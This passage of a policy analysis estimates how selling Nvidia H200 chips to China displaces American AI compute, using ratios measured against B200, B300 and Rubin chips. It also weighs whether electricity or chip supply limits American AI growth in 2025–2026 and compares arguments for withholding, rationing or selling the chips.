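The ratio also changes if something other than memory is the scarcest input. A B200 has two logic dies and an H200 has one, so if dies were the limit, an H200 would displace half a B200 and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Dies were unlikely to be the limit in 2025, because the same four companies used only about 10% of the most advanced logic capacity. They used much more of the packaging capacity, 84% in the fourth quarter. If packaging were the limit, an H200 would also displace less than one B200, because it takes up less of a packaging wafer.

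### When does America lose more than China gains?

IFP concludes that the United States loses more computing power than China gains "from every H200 exported". That is true only if the displacement share, *d*, is high enough. If Nvidia makes *N* new H200s for China, then:

American loss in B200s = *N* × 0.75 × *d*

Each H200 sold to China therefore reduces American buyers' compute by 3,375 × *d* teraflops and adds 1,979 to China's. America loses more raw compute than China gains when *d* is above 1,979 / 3,375, or about 0.59.

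The previous section's two estimates of *d* fall on either side of this threshold. America loses 1.3 times as much compute as China gains if *d* is 0.75, the estimate for capacity that Nvidia keeps, and 0.8 times as much if *d* is 0.45, the estimate for capacity that Nvidia gives up. IFP's own evidence that 75% of AI compute is in the United States therefore suggests a ratio closer to 1.3 than 1.7.

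American labs can be worse off even below the threshold. At a displacement share of 0.3, China gains nearly twice as much compute as America loses, but selling China 100,000 H200s still leaves American buyers with 22,500 fewer B200s.

### Other chips and other measures

The ratio of 1.7 compares the H200 with the B200, but by the fourth quarter of 2025 the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales, according to Epoch AI. A B300 has eight 12-high stacks of memory, or 96 dies, and an H200 has 48 dies, so an H200 displaces at most half a B300. The B300's FP8 speed is about the same as the B200's, so the ratio falls to 1.1 when the H200 is compared with the B300.

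The ratio is much higher for Rubin, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, about twice the memory of an H200. If a gigabyte of HBM4 takes as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of HBM3e, each H200 displaces half a Rubin, or 8,750 teraflops. America would then lose 4.4 times as much compute as China gains.

| Chip made for China | Chip that American buyers forgo | Most displaced per Chinese chip | American FP8 loss divided by China's gain, if *d* = 1 | Break-even *d* |
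|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | B200 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| H200 | B300 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| H200 | Rubin | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| H20 | H100 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.15 |

Which H200 row applies depends on how long the Chinese orders continue, because memory makers need time to switch to the taller stacks for B300s or to HBM4. For a short production run in early 2026, the B200 is the best comparison. If Nvidia made H200s for China throughout 2027, a large part of the loss would probably be in Rubins. The Rubin figure is the least certain, because spare memory capacity produces more Rubins only if TSMC also has the 3-nanometre wafers for them.

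If Nvidia books extra capacity for China that other chip designers would have used, the chips lost are theirs rather than Nvidia's. IFP estimates maximum ratios of nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. The MI355X and Trainium3 comparisons are approximate because those chips use a slightly different 8-bit format.

FP8 speed matters most for training. When an AI model answers users, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so memory bandwidth is a better measure of its usefulness. An H200 moves 4,800 gigabytes per second, and 0.75 of a B200 moves about 5,775. By this measure, America loses at most 1.2 times what China gains, and the break-even displacement share rises to 0.83. By memory capacity, America loses almost exactly what China gains, as expected when both chips use the same memory stacks.

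FP4, a newer number format, has the opposite effect. It uses four bits for each number and roughly doubles the speed of Blackwell chips, but Hoppers can't calculate in it. For work that suits FP4, the ratio against the B200 could reach 3.4. IFP mostly used FP8 in its December 2025 report because leading labs used it more than FP4, even on Blackwells. An H200 can also store a model in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which gives it much of FP4's benefit when memory is the bottleneck.

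The amount of American compute lost for each H20 sold to China depends heavily on the measure. The logic die and packaging in each H20 could have made one H100, so American buyers would have lost 1,979 teraflops for China's 296, or 6.7 times as much. (If memory were the limit, the stacks in one H20 would most likely supply 1.2 H100s.) By memory bandwidth, they would have lost only about 0.85 times what China gained, because the H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 roughly 3,400. The H20 was therefore a poor use of a Hopper die for training but a good one for serving models, which depends more on bandwidth.

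Nvidia's claim in September 2025 that the H20 had not reduced its supply of other chips is hard to accept for H20s packaged between December 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the April 2025 ban left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, and assumes that it had completed about nine-tenths of them since January. They would have been packaged mainly in those three months. In the two quarters covering that period, the four chip designers used 98% and 99% of the world's CoWoS capacity, so Nvidia could probably have packaged other chips instead. However, Epoch AI calls its packaging estimate for early 2025 fragile, and Nvidia ended that year with unsold H200s, so American buyers might not have wanted hundreds of thousands more Hoppers.

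Some published comparisons are wrong because they mix dense and sparse speeds. TechInsights wrote that the H200 delivers 13 times the performance of the H20, but it divided the H200's sparse figure of 3,958 by the H20's dense figure of 296. The correct ratio is 6.7. The same mistake would distort a comparison of the H200 with the B200. America would seem to lose 0.85 times as much compute as China gains if the H200's figure were sparse and the B200's dense, and 3.4 times as much if the two were swapped.

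### How large is the loss?

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. At $27,000 each, that is roughly 89,000 H200s. They could have displaced at most 67,000 B200s, or almost none if Nvidia supplied them from its old stock. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that the first licensed H200 shipments, in the previous quarter, were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is fewer than 33,000 chips at the same price.

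Such numbers are easier to compare with American purchases if we count different chips in one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's dense 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. An H200 counts as 1 and a B200 as about 2.3.

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, nearly two-thirds of the AI compute that Epoch AI measured, according to *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026). The world total for the quarter was therefore about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 33 million H100-equivalents would be added in 2026, compared with a world stock of just over 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

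If the United States gets 75% of the new chips, in line with IFP's figure for its share of existing compute, American sites will add about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, although some of their data centres are abroad.

The table shows the American compute lost for four quantities of H200s, using the ratio for the B200. The calculation counts every chip as newly made and sets the displacement share to 1, so each loss is a maximum. At a displacement share of 0.75, the losses would be a quarter smaller.

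| Quantity | H200s | Most B200s forgone | Loss in H100-equivalents | Share of American additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 | 89,000 | 67,000 | 150,000 | 0.6% |
| Limit on approvals reported in Beijing | 200,000 | 150,000 | 340,000 | 1.4% |
| New H200s made by early March 2026 | 250,000 | 188,000 | 430,000 | 1.7% |
| Ceiling under the US export rule | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 1.7 million | 7% |

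Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, according to a July report by The Information that AsiaOne cites. The ceiling of one million, IFP's upper estimate, is cumulative, not annual, and IFP doesn't expect it to grow much.

Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, so the loss at the ceiling might be anywhere from 5% to 10% of American additions. If the capacity would otherwise have made Rubins instead of B200s, the loss would be about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or 18%. TSMC and the memory makers could not have converted that much capacity within 2026, but a ratio based on the B200 may become too low as American labs move to Rubin.

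Selling China even the full million H200s would deprive American buyers of less than four weeks' worth of new compute at the average rate for 2026, if the lost chips were B200s. That is a modest delay for the country as a whole. But the lost compute, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, is close to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which IFP estimates at about two million H200s' worth. If the loss fell mainly on one or two companies, and they had the electricity to run the missing chips, it would matter a great deal to them.

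None of this covers the more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered. The cards probably don't use HBM, in which case a ratio based on HBM can't measure how much American compute they displace. Each card probably displaces much less than an H200 does, because some of the logic wafers used for the cards would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops, but Chinese companies have ordered several times as many cards as the export rule allows for the H200.

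## Is American AI growth limited by power or by chips?

A Chinese order that takes chips from American companies reduces their compute only if they had the electricity to run those chips. Executives have disagreed about whether American companies have enough electricity, and some have changed their answers. But a shortage of power and a shortage of chips should each leave signs that outsiders can check.

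| What to look at | If power is the limit | If chips are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Chips wait in warehouses | Powered halls stand empty |
| Waiting time for new chips | Gets shorter | Stays long or grows |
| Price of new chips | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Price of sites with power | Includes a large premium | Includes little premium |
| Rent for chips already running | Rises | Rises |

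Rising chip rents could result from a shortage of either chips or power, because customers rent chips that are running. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. If those highly uncertain figures are roughly right, compute is becoming scarcer, but the cause could be too few chips or too few places to run them.

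Comparing chip rents with sales of new chips is more useful. If rents rise while new chips are hard to sell, customers probably lack places to run them.

Long order backlogs can also mislead, because they show that customers want chips but not that they could run more of them today. Companies order chips many months ahead, often for buildings that don't exist yet. A company with no spare electricity may order new chips to replace less efficient ones.

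### What executives mean by "power"

An executive who complains about power may mean that the country generates too little electricity, that the local utility can't yet connect a large new site, or that the data centre itself isn't finished.

The United States does not seem to be short of generating capacity overall. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter power* estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) at full load. This is 2.5 times the chips' own rated power because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the American share would be about 22 GW. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* calculates that 50 GW would be almost 5% of American generating capacity, so 22 GW would be about 2%.

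But new sites need electricity soon and in particular places. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that American electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, so the energy system was not equipped for rapid growth. It expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called meeting that need a significant challenge.

Some companies avoid waiting for the grid by generating electricity on their own sites. An analyst on Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call said many of the company's customers were pursuing this "behind the meter" power. These companies have to wait for generators instead, and they still need a finished building.

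### The case for power in late 2025

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the best-known evidence of a power shortage. He said on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He said his problem was a lack of "warm shells" (buildings with power and cooling ready for servers), not the supply of chips.

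Nadella's statement is direct evidence that chips were in storage, and he was in a position to know. But he was describing a shortage of finished buildings close to power, which Microsoft had helped to cause. SemiAnalysis reports that about a year earlier, Microsoft had paused much of its data-centre construction and slowed its commitments to OpenAI. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis described a slowdown of 1.5 GW in the sites Microsoft was building for itself. At about 3 kilowatts for each B200 and its share of the site, that would have been enough for roughly 500,000 B200s.

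OpenAI turned to other suppliers in 2025, signing large compute contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale, SB Energy, Amazon and Google. Those companies evidently expected to find sites and power that Microsoft didn't have, although opening the data centres will be much harder than signing the contracts.

Unsold H200s are better evidence that the problem extended beyond Microsoft. Nvidia ended 2025 with about 700,000 of them, even though a company with empty powered halls could have bought them immediately. This suggests few American companies had powered space to spare, beyond what they were keeping for Blackwells.

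Hopper sales fell less than the figure of 23,000 H100s and H200s for the last quarter of 2025 suggests, because that figure covers only sales up to 26 October, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. At that rate, Nvidia would have sold about 80,000 in the full quarter, and its unsold stock would have lasted about two years, not the seven implied by the incomplete figure. Sales had still fallen by about 90% from their 2024 peak.

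Other sources also describe power as the main limit, but they are weaker evidence. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues partly from the scale of demand, citing an estimate that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. That figure doesn't show that chips are sitting unused for lack of power. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes a report by Bloom Energy that puts electricity ahead of capital, land and network connections as the limit on new data centres. Bloom sells on-site power generation equipment, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The summary also doesn't compare electricity with chips as a constraint.

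Nvidia had the opposite incentive. On the November 2025 call, an analyst asked Jensen Huang whether power, financing, memory or foundry capacity was the biggest bottleneck. Huang wouldn't choose and said "they're all constraints". But he was "quite confident" about Nvidia's supply chain, which he said the company could see and control better than the rest. He said land, power, buildings and financing were not easy either, but were solvable.

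Huang's answer gives some support to the view that power is the limit, since he sounded surer of the supply of chips than of sites. But an executive speaking to investors is likely to say that his own company's supply is in good order. Nadella also had a reason to talk about power, because he was explaining why Microsoft did not have a glut of compute.

### The case for chips in 2026

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, listed in its *AI energy use*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

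One reason to agree is that electricity is cheap compared with what a chip can earn. Based on Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5, an H200 and its share of the site draw about 1.75 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $1,500. At the typical rent of $4.00 an hour in late 2025, the same chip could earn about $35,000 a year. Its owner could pay several times the normal price for electricity and still earn more than by leaving the chip in a warehouse. High prices should therefore bring in power that would normally be too expensive, such as small generators on site, though even these take time to install.

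TSMC described a chip shortage through most of 2026. Huang was less definite about the shortage in March, when he said he most wanted land, power and buildings to be ready sooner.

The best evidence about what limits growth in late 2026 is that Nvidia raised its growth forecast in November partly because of additional supply. More supply would hardly have raised expected sales if customers had nowhere to put the chips. Some customers may be buying for sites that will open later, but they have reason not to buy too early, because newer chips will be better.

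Nvidia favours customers whose sites and financing are ready, which is evidence of both shortages. It has to choose among customers because it has more orders than it can fill. But readiness wouldn't help it choose if every customer had a finished site and financing, so some buyers must have been short of buildings or money.

Google's supplier Broadcom also shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. If each draws 960 watts, the rating of a TPU v7, that quarter's shipments would need about 1.9 GW of site power. The buyers presumably expected to have that power soon.

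Microsoft's latest results fit either explanation. Its Azure cloud business brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, 48% more than a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Microsoft had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion but spent $45.2 billion. Late chips could explain the difference, but so could late buildings or the timing of payments. Azure's rapid growth does show that Microsoft was getting a good deal of new capacity running, a year after Nadella complained about chips he couldn't plug in.

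### One year of chips, in gigawatts

A more direct test is to compare the electricity a year's new chips need with the powered capacity American companies add in a year.

1. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD sold chips with a combined maximum draw of about 6.0 GW worldwide between October 2024 and September 2025. This is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, leaving out the H20 and Amazon's oldest chips.
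2. Multiplying by 2.5 for the rest of the site gives 15 GW.
3. If 72% of the chips went to the United States, they needed about 11 GW there.

The 2.5 multiplier is the least certain part. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips, which would reduce the American figure to about 9 GW. Nvidia's plan for Rubin sites allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU in total, barely more than the chip's own maximum, so new sites may need even less. But the 72% share may be too low, because it was calculated with chips that China made for itself included, and the 6.0 GW excludes them.

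The need for electricity is also growing quickly. The total computing power of each year's new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that their energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Each year's chips therefore need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's (2.5 / 1.4). At that rate, the chips that reached the United States in the year to September 2026 needed about 19 GW.

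Available power is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's 30 GW figure for AI data centres can't serve as a check, because it is calculated from chip sales and shows how much power the chips would need, whether or not their owners have it. Forecasts of American capacity give two rough comparisons.

| Measure | GW per year |
|---|---|
| Site power needed by new American AI chips, year to September 2025 | 11 |
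| The same for the year to September 2026, if the trend held | 19 |
| New AI capacity if the United States just reaches Anthropic's 50 GW by the end of 2028 | 9 |
| Growth of all American data centres from 2025 to 2028, as Bloom Energy projects it | 23 |

If American companies reach only 50 GW of power by the end of 2028, they will have far more chips than they can run. Under Bloom's projection, they would have enough power for the chips of 2026, but not for those of 2027 if the trend continues.

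Neither forecast measures how much power companies have actually connected. Anthropic's figure is the minimum AI would need, and the industry may already be passing it. Bloom's covers data centres of every kind, and its starting point looks too high. It puts the computing load of American data centres at 80 GW in 2025, but CSIS cites an estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, which is an average of only 20 GW. For both to be right, two years of growth and the capacity that data centres leave unused at times would have to explain a fourfold difference.

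Estimates of existing capacity are no more reliable. Epoch AI's earlier report on frontier training used a baseline of 5 GW for American AI data centres, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 GW. If both figures were right for the same date, more than three-quarters of the country's AI chips would have been in storage. Companies would hardly have kept increasing their orders with so many chips unused, so the 5 GW figure was probably out of date or too low.

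Some chips would be waiting even if power were plentiful, because they take time to install after delivery. In the third quarter of 2025, companies worldwide bought chips that needed about 5 GW of site power, and American companies bought about 3.6 GW of that. If installation takes three months, American companies would have had about 3.6 GW of chips waiting at any time. So the chips Nadella had in inventory are evidence of a power shortage only because he said he had nowhere to plug them in.

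There is some evidence that the leading companies can find power quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about 2.3-fold growth a year, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in the power that new chips need. But the largest site is weak evidence of how quickly all the smaller ones can get power.

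### Why companies can face opposite shortages

Even if the national totals matched, some companies could be short of power while others were short of chips. Suppose one company has 50,000 chips and power for 40,000, while another has 30,000 chips and power for 40,000. Together they have 80,000 chips and enough power for all of them, but they can run only 70,000. The second company could use another 10,000 chips immediately, but the first would have no power to run them.

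Companies can reduce the mismatch by renting from one another, as OpenAI did with Oracle and CoreWeave. Chips are also easier to move than power stations, so a company that can't get a power connection in one state may find one in another, such as Texas. Data Center Frontier reports that Texas could become the largest American data-centre market by 2028, with more than 40 GW, because it has plenty of land and power.

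Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and answering users each use about a third of AI's electricity. Companies can answer users from many separate sites, but large training runs have usually needed many chips close together. A lab training a frontier model might therefore be waiting for one large site while there is spare power elsewhere.

In April 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate project to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating, in Abilene, Texas. Six more American sites were under construction. Most of the capacity was due years later, so the gap doesn't mean the project was late. But OpenAI could be short of finished buildings at Stargate while the cloud companies it rents from were short of chips.

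Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping Hoppers to China, the H200s in Hong Kong could help show whether power or chips limit American AI growth. The 600,000 chips there would need about 1 GW of site power. If Nvidia is free to offer them elsewhere and American companies buy them quickly, those companies must have powered space and too few chips to fill it. If the H200s stay in storage while rental prices for Hoppers already running keep rising, power or buildings are probably the tighter limit.

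### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, chips probably limit the growth of American AI more than power does, although some companies are mainly waiting for finished buildings. Power was a bigger limit in late 2025, when Microsoft was storing chips and few companies wanted the available H200s. An extra Blackwell or Rubin chip delivered today would probably be running in the United States within a few months, but not necessarily at the lab that wanted it most.

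This judgement rests mainly on what suppliers say and how much their customers buy, because the estimates of powered capacity are too uncertain to settle it. The balance could also change quickly. If the electricity needed for new chips keeps growing about 1.8 times a year, American companies will have to open sites faster every year to keep up. Most of the wafers from TSMC's current investment will arrive in 2028 and 2029, and if the sites aren't ready by then, power could become the main limit.

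## If power is the limit, what is left of each side's case?

Some American companies have already had more chips than they could run, and power may limit the whole industry once TSMC's new factories open in 2028 and 2029. A company that can't run any more chips can lose new chips to a Chinese buyer without losing compute, unless those chips are more efficient than the ones it is running.

### A site with 100 megawatts

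A site's usable compute depends on two limits, and the lower one decides:

Usable compute = the smaller of (number of chips × speed per chip) and (power × speed per watt)

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its chips, with separate power for cooling and everything else. A B200 draws up to 1 kilowatt and an H200 up to 0.7, so the site can run 100,000 B200s or about 143,000 H200s. Now suppose Nvidia makes 10,000 new H200s for China and the site gets 7,500 fewer B200s as a result, which is the most those H200s could displace if memory is the scarcest input.

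| B200s the site would have had | B200s it could have run | B200s it can run after losing 7,500 | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 72,500 | 9.4% |
| 105,000 | 100,000 | 97,500 | 2.5% |
| 120,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None for now |

With 80,000 chips, the site has spare power, so every missing chip would have been running. If it has 120,000 chips, 20,000 of them are in storage, and losing 7,500 of those does not reduce its compute until more electricity arrives.

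The model slightly understates the value of spare chips. An operator with room in its racks could install all 120,000 chips and run each at lower power. Cutting a chip's power usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage, so the spare chips would add some compute, and the operator would have less compute without them.

### Replacing old chips with new ones

A site with no spare power and no chips in storage can still add compute by replacing its chips with more efficient ones. Suppose H200s use all 100 megawatts, and the operator wants to replace some of them with B200s.

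1. A B200 needs 1 kilowatt, so the operator has to switch off 1.43 H200s to run it.
2. Those H200s performed 1.43 × 1,979, or about 2,827 teraflops.
3. The B200 performs 4,500, so the swap adds 1,673 teraflops.
4. If the B200 never arrives, the site misses out on those 1,673 teraflops, which is 37% of what a B200 can do.

If it lost 7,500 B200s, this site would miss out on a 4.4% increase in compute. The operator would have good reason to want the swap, because each B200 would add about 85% of an H200's compute, and that much compute earned about $30,000 a year at typical late-2025 rents.

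The effect is larger for Rubin. A Rubin draws up to 2.3 kilowatts and runs at 17,500 teraflops. The same power could run 2.3 B200s, with a combined speed of 10,350 teraflops. The last column of the table shows how much compute American sites would lose for each unit China gains, if every displaced chip would have gone to a site of that type.

| American site | Missing chip | Share of the chip's compute that the site loses | American loss divided by China's gain |
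|---|---|---|---|
| Has spare power | B200 | 100% | 1.7 |
| Has B200s in storage | B200 | None for now | 0 |
| Full of H200s | B200 | 37% | 0.6 |
| Full of B200s | Rubin | 41% | 1.8 |
| Full of H200s | Rubin | 63% | 2.8 |

If the chips America loses are B200s, a power shortage cuts its compute loss to about a third of the usual size, or to nothing. Even with no spare electricity, America could lose more compute than China gains if the chips are Rubins. The Rubin figures are less certain because they assume that TSMC has enough 3-nanometre wafers to turn the freed memory capacity into Rubins.

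A power-bound buyer therefore has little use for old chips. If it has B200s in storage, installing an H200 would use 0.7 kilowatts that could run 0.7 of a B200, and the site would lose 1,171 teraflops, so the buyer should refuse the H200 even if it is free. This helps Nvidia's case for the chips it already had in stock at the end of 2025, since selling those to China took little from companies that could not have used them well.

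A power limit weakens Nvidia's case for making more chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Patel in April 2026 that the United States was short of energy, so Nvidia had to keep increasing its chips' performance per watt. He said that where electricity is free, performance per watt doesn't matter and old chips will do. If he was right, American buyers needed Blackwells and Rubins more than buyers elsewhere did. Each new H200 uses memory capacity that could have gone into one of those chips.

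### When and where the missing chips would have run

A power shortage can also delay a loss of compute. Suppose the site that would have had 120,000 B200s gets another 20 megawatts after a year. It then has enough power for 120,000 chips but has only 112,500, so from then on it has about 6% less compute than it would have had.

When the power arrives, the owner might not mind missing the B200s, because the 7.5 megawatts they would have used could run about 3,300 Rubins, which together are some 70% faster than the B200s. Chips in storage lose value with every new generation, so the longer the power takes to arrive, the less it matters that some of them went to China. This is true only if the owner can get Rubins when the power comes.

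Huang's view of the timing supports Nvidia's case. He expects suppliers to end any chip shortage within two or three years, but told Patel that energy takes "a long time". If he is right, manufacturers could replace a chip that an American lab lost to China in 2026 before the lab had the power to run it. But if chips are the tighter limit in 2026 and power only becomes tighter around 2028, labs would lose compute immediately, and the later power shortage would not make up for that loss.

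The loss also depends on which company gets fewer chips. If Nvidia delivers 7,500 fewer B200s to a company with 20,000 in storage, nobody loses compute for now. If the company has empty racks instead, it loses the compute from all 7,500. Nvidia has told investors that it gives priority to customers whose sites are ready. If so, the chips it diverts to China would mostly have gone to buyers who had power, which undermines the argument that displacement is harmless. That argument works only if Nvidia has already supplied every site that is ready.

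An American company that can't find power at home may find it abroad. A lab with a powered site waiting in another country loses the full value of a chip it can't get, even if every site in the United States is full. Foreign sites have their own limits, including the need for US government permission. In May 2025 Trump promised partnerships in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates involving millions of Nvidia chips. Six months later the Commerce Department had approved 35,000 for Saudi and Emirati companies, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The commerce secretary had reportedly wanted the Emirates to make their promised investments in the United States first.

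The November 2026 rule on remote access may free up data centre space abroad. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to Tang's Associated Press report, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Qualifying American companies can still place chips in Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

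The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If so, many buildings with power in Southeast Asia will need new tenants, which could include American labs.

### How much of the American lead each part accounts for

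A shortage of electricity in the United States does nothing to reduce what China gets. The American lead in new compute is America's additions, *A*, divided by China's, *C*. If chip sales cost America *a* and give China *c*, then:

New lead = (*A* − *a*) / (*C* + *c*)

For 2026, *A* is about 25 million H100-equivalents. IFP estimated a 21-fold lead without exports or smuggling when it measured Blackwells by their FP8 speed, so *C* would be about 1.19 million. The 25 million and the 21 come from different sources, but other evidence supports a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, or under 0.9 million H100-equivalents.

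Selling China a million H200s, the most that the American export rule could allow, would raise China's additions from 1.19 to 2.19 million H200-equivalents and divide America's lead by 1.84. If the missing chips were B200s, America would lose at most 1.7 million H200-equivalents, which would divide the lead by another 1.07. China's gain would then account for roughly nine-tenths of the change. If the missing chips were Rubins, America's loss could reach 4.4 million and divide the lead by another 1.21, and China's gain would account for about three-quarters of the change. The table shows how the lead depends on what limits American companies, at three volumes of sales, when the missing chips are B200s.

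| H200s sold to China | Americans have chips in storage | American sites are full of H200s and lose B200s | Americans have spare power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 200,000 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 1 million | 11.4 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| 3 million | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Every case in the table has America adding 25 million H100-equivalents. If a power shortage limited the usable additions to 20 million, the lead would start at about 17 instead of 21, and selling China a million H200s would still divide it by 1.84.

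The columns differ little until sales reach the millions. Someone who opposes the sales because they shrink the American lead has almost as much reason to oppose them when American companies are short of power. But which column applies matters a great deal to someone who worries only about American labs' compute. For every million H200s sold, the labs' loss ranges from nothing to 1.7 million H100-equivalents if the chips they go without are B200s, and could be more if they are Rubins.

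A power shortage would also make it harder to restore the American lead. To return to a 21-to-1 ratio after selling China a million H200s, American companies would have to add another 21 million H100-equivalents. About 9 million B200s would provide that, but they would need 9 gigawatts for the chips and around 23 gigawatts for the complete sites. All the AI chips that reached the United States in the year to September 2026 needed an estimated 19 gigawatts. Rubins could provide the same compute with about 5.5 gigawatts for the chips, if Nvidia could make enough of them.

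### Chips without electricity in Hong Kong

China gains compute only from chips it can run, and in 2026 several hundred thousand of its H200s were in places that could not power them.

American licences let each approved Chinese company buy up to 100,000 H200s. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of these chips off the mainland and was directing them to Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The licences also covered Hong Kong. But the city did not have enough suitable data centres, and a power shortage made it hard to quickly build more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*.

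The 600,000 H200s in storage there by November would need about 1 gigawatt of site power. They amount to half of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that China would otherwise add in 2026. That would be a very large gain for China, but the stored chips have added no usable compute so far.

The lack of power is only part of the explanation. AsiaOne's November report blames only Beijing's refusal to approve large imports and doesn't mention electricity. Both accounts can be true, since the import policy keeps the chips out of mainland data centres while the power shortage keeps Hong Kong from using them. It is unclear how severe that shortage is, because both August articles rely on the same Financial Times report and neither gives a figure for the city's spare capacity.

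Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China as a whole has reached a similar point. He says it is now constrained mainly by reliable electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and the ability to put AI to work in organisations, rather than by access to a particular chip. If he is right, the table overstates China's gain from H200 sales, because some of the chips would sit unused on the mainland too until power was available.

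Most of the evidence from the mainland, however, suggests that buyers there could put more chips to use. The price of an H200 server on the unofficial market tripled in a year, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that for machines they couldn't run. The AI company DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). If Huang is right, China also has powered data centres standing empty. If Beijing let the Hong Kong chips in, China could probably realise much of its gain within months.

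### Withhold the chips, ration them or sell the surplus?

People who accept that America is short of power can still draw opposite conclusions about exports.

McGuire argues for withholding the chips on the grounds that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, which leaves computing hardware as America's only advantage. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* he calls export controls on AI chips "the only U.S. policy capable of slowing China's AI progress". Phillips-Robins reports that Rush Doshi, a former China official on the National Security Council, similarly warned that China's strengths in engineering and electricity made the decision to export chips "possibly decisive in the AI race".

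An American power shortage strengthens this argument, because America can't then offset chip sales to China by building more compute of its own. Withholding chips becomes one of the few ways left to keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute from falling.

Hsu replies that withholding chips slows China more than it stops it, because China's own chips are improving and trained models can run on less advanced hardware. The dispute is partly about how long the delay would last. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A delay of that length matters much more if the next few years are the most important ones than if the competition lasts for decades.

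Phillips-Robins, who takes a middle position, thinks the number of chips sold matters far more than which chip it is, and that Washington could allow sales of a few hundred thousand H200s, one licence at a time, in return for concessions from Beijing. The figures above support him on quantity, since 200,000 H200s would lower the lead only from 21 to about 18. In his forecasts, McGuire assumes 3 million H200s in 2026, three times the ceiling in the export rule that Washington adopted a month later.

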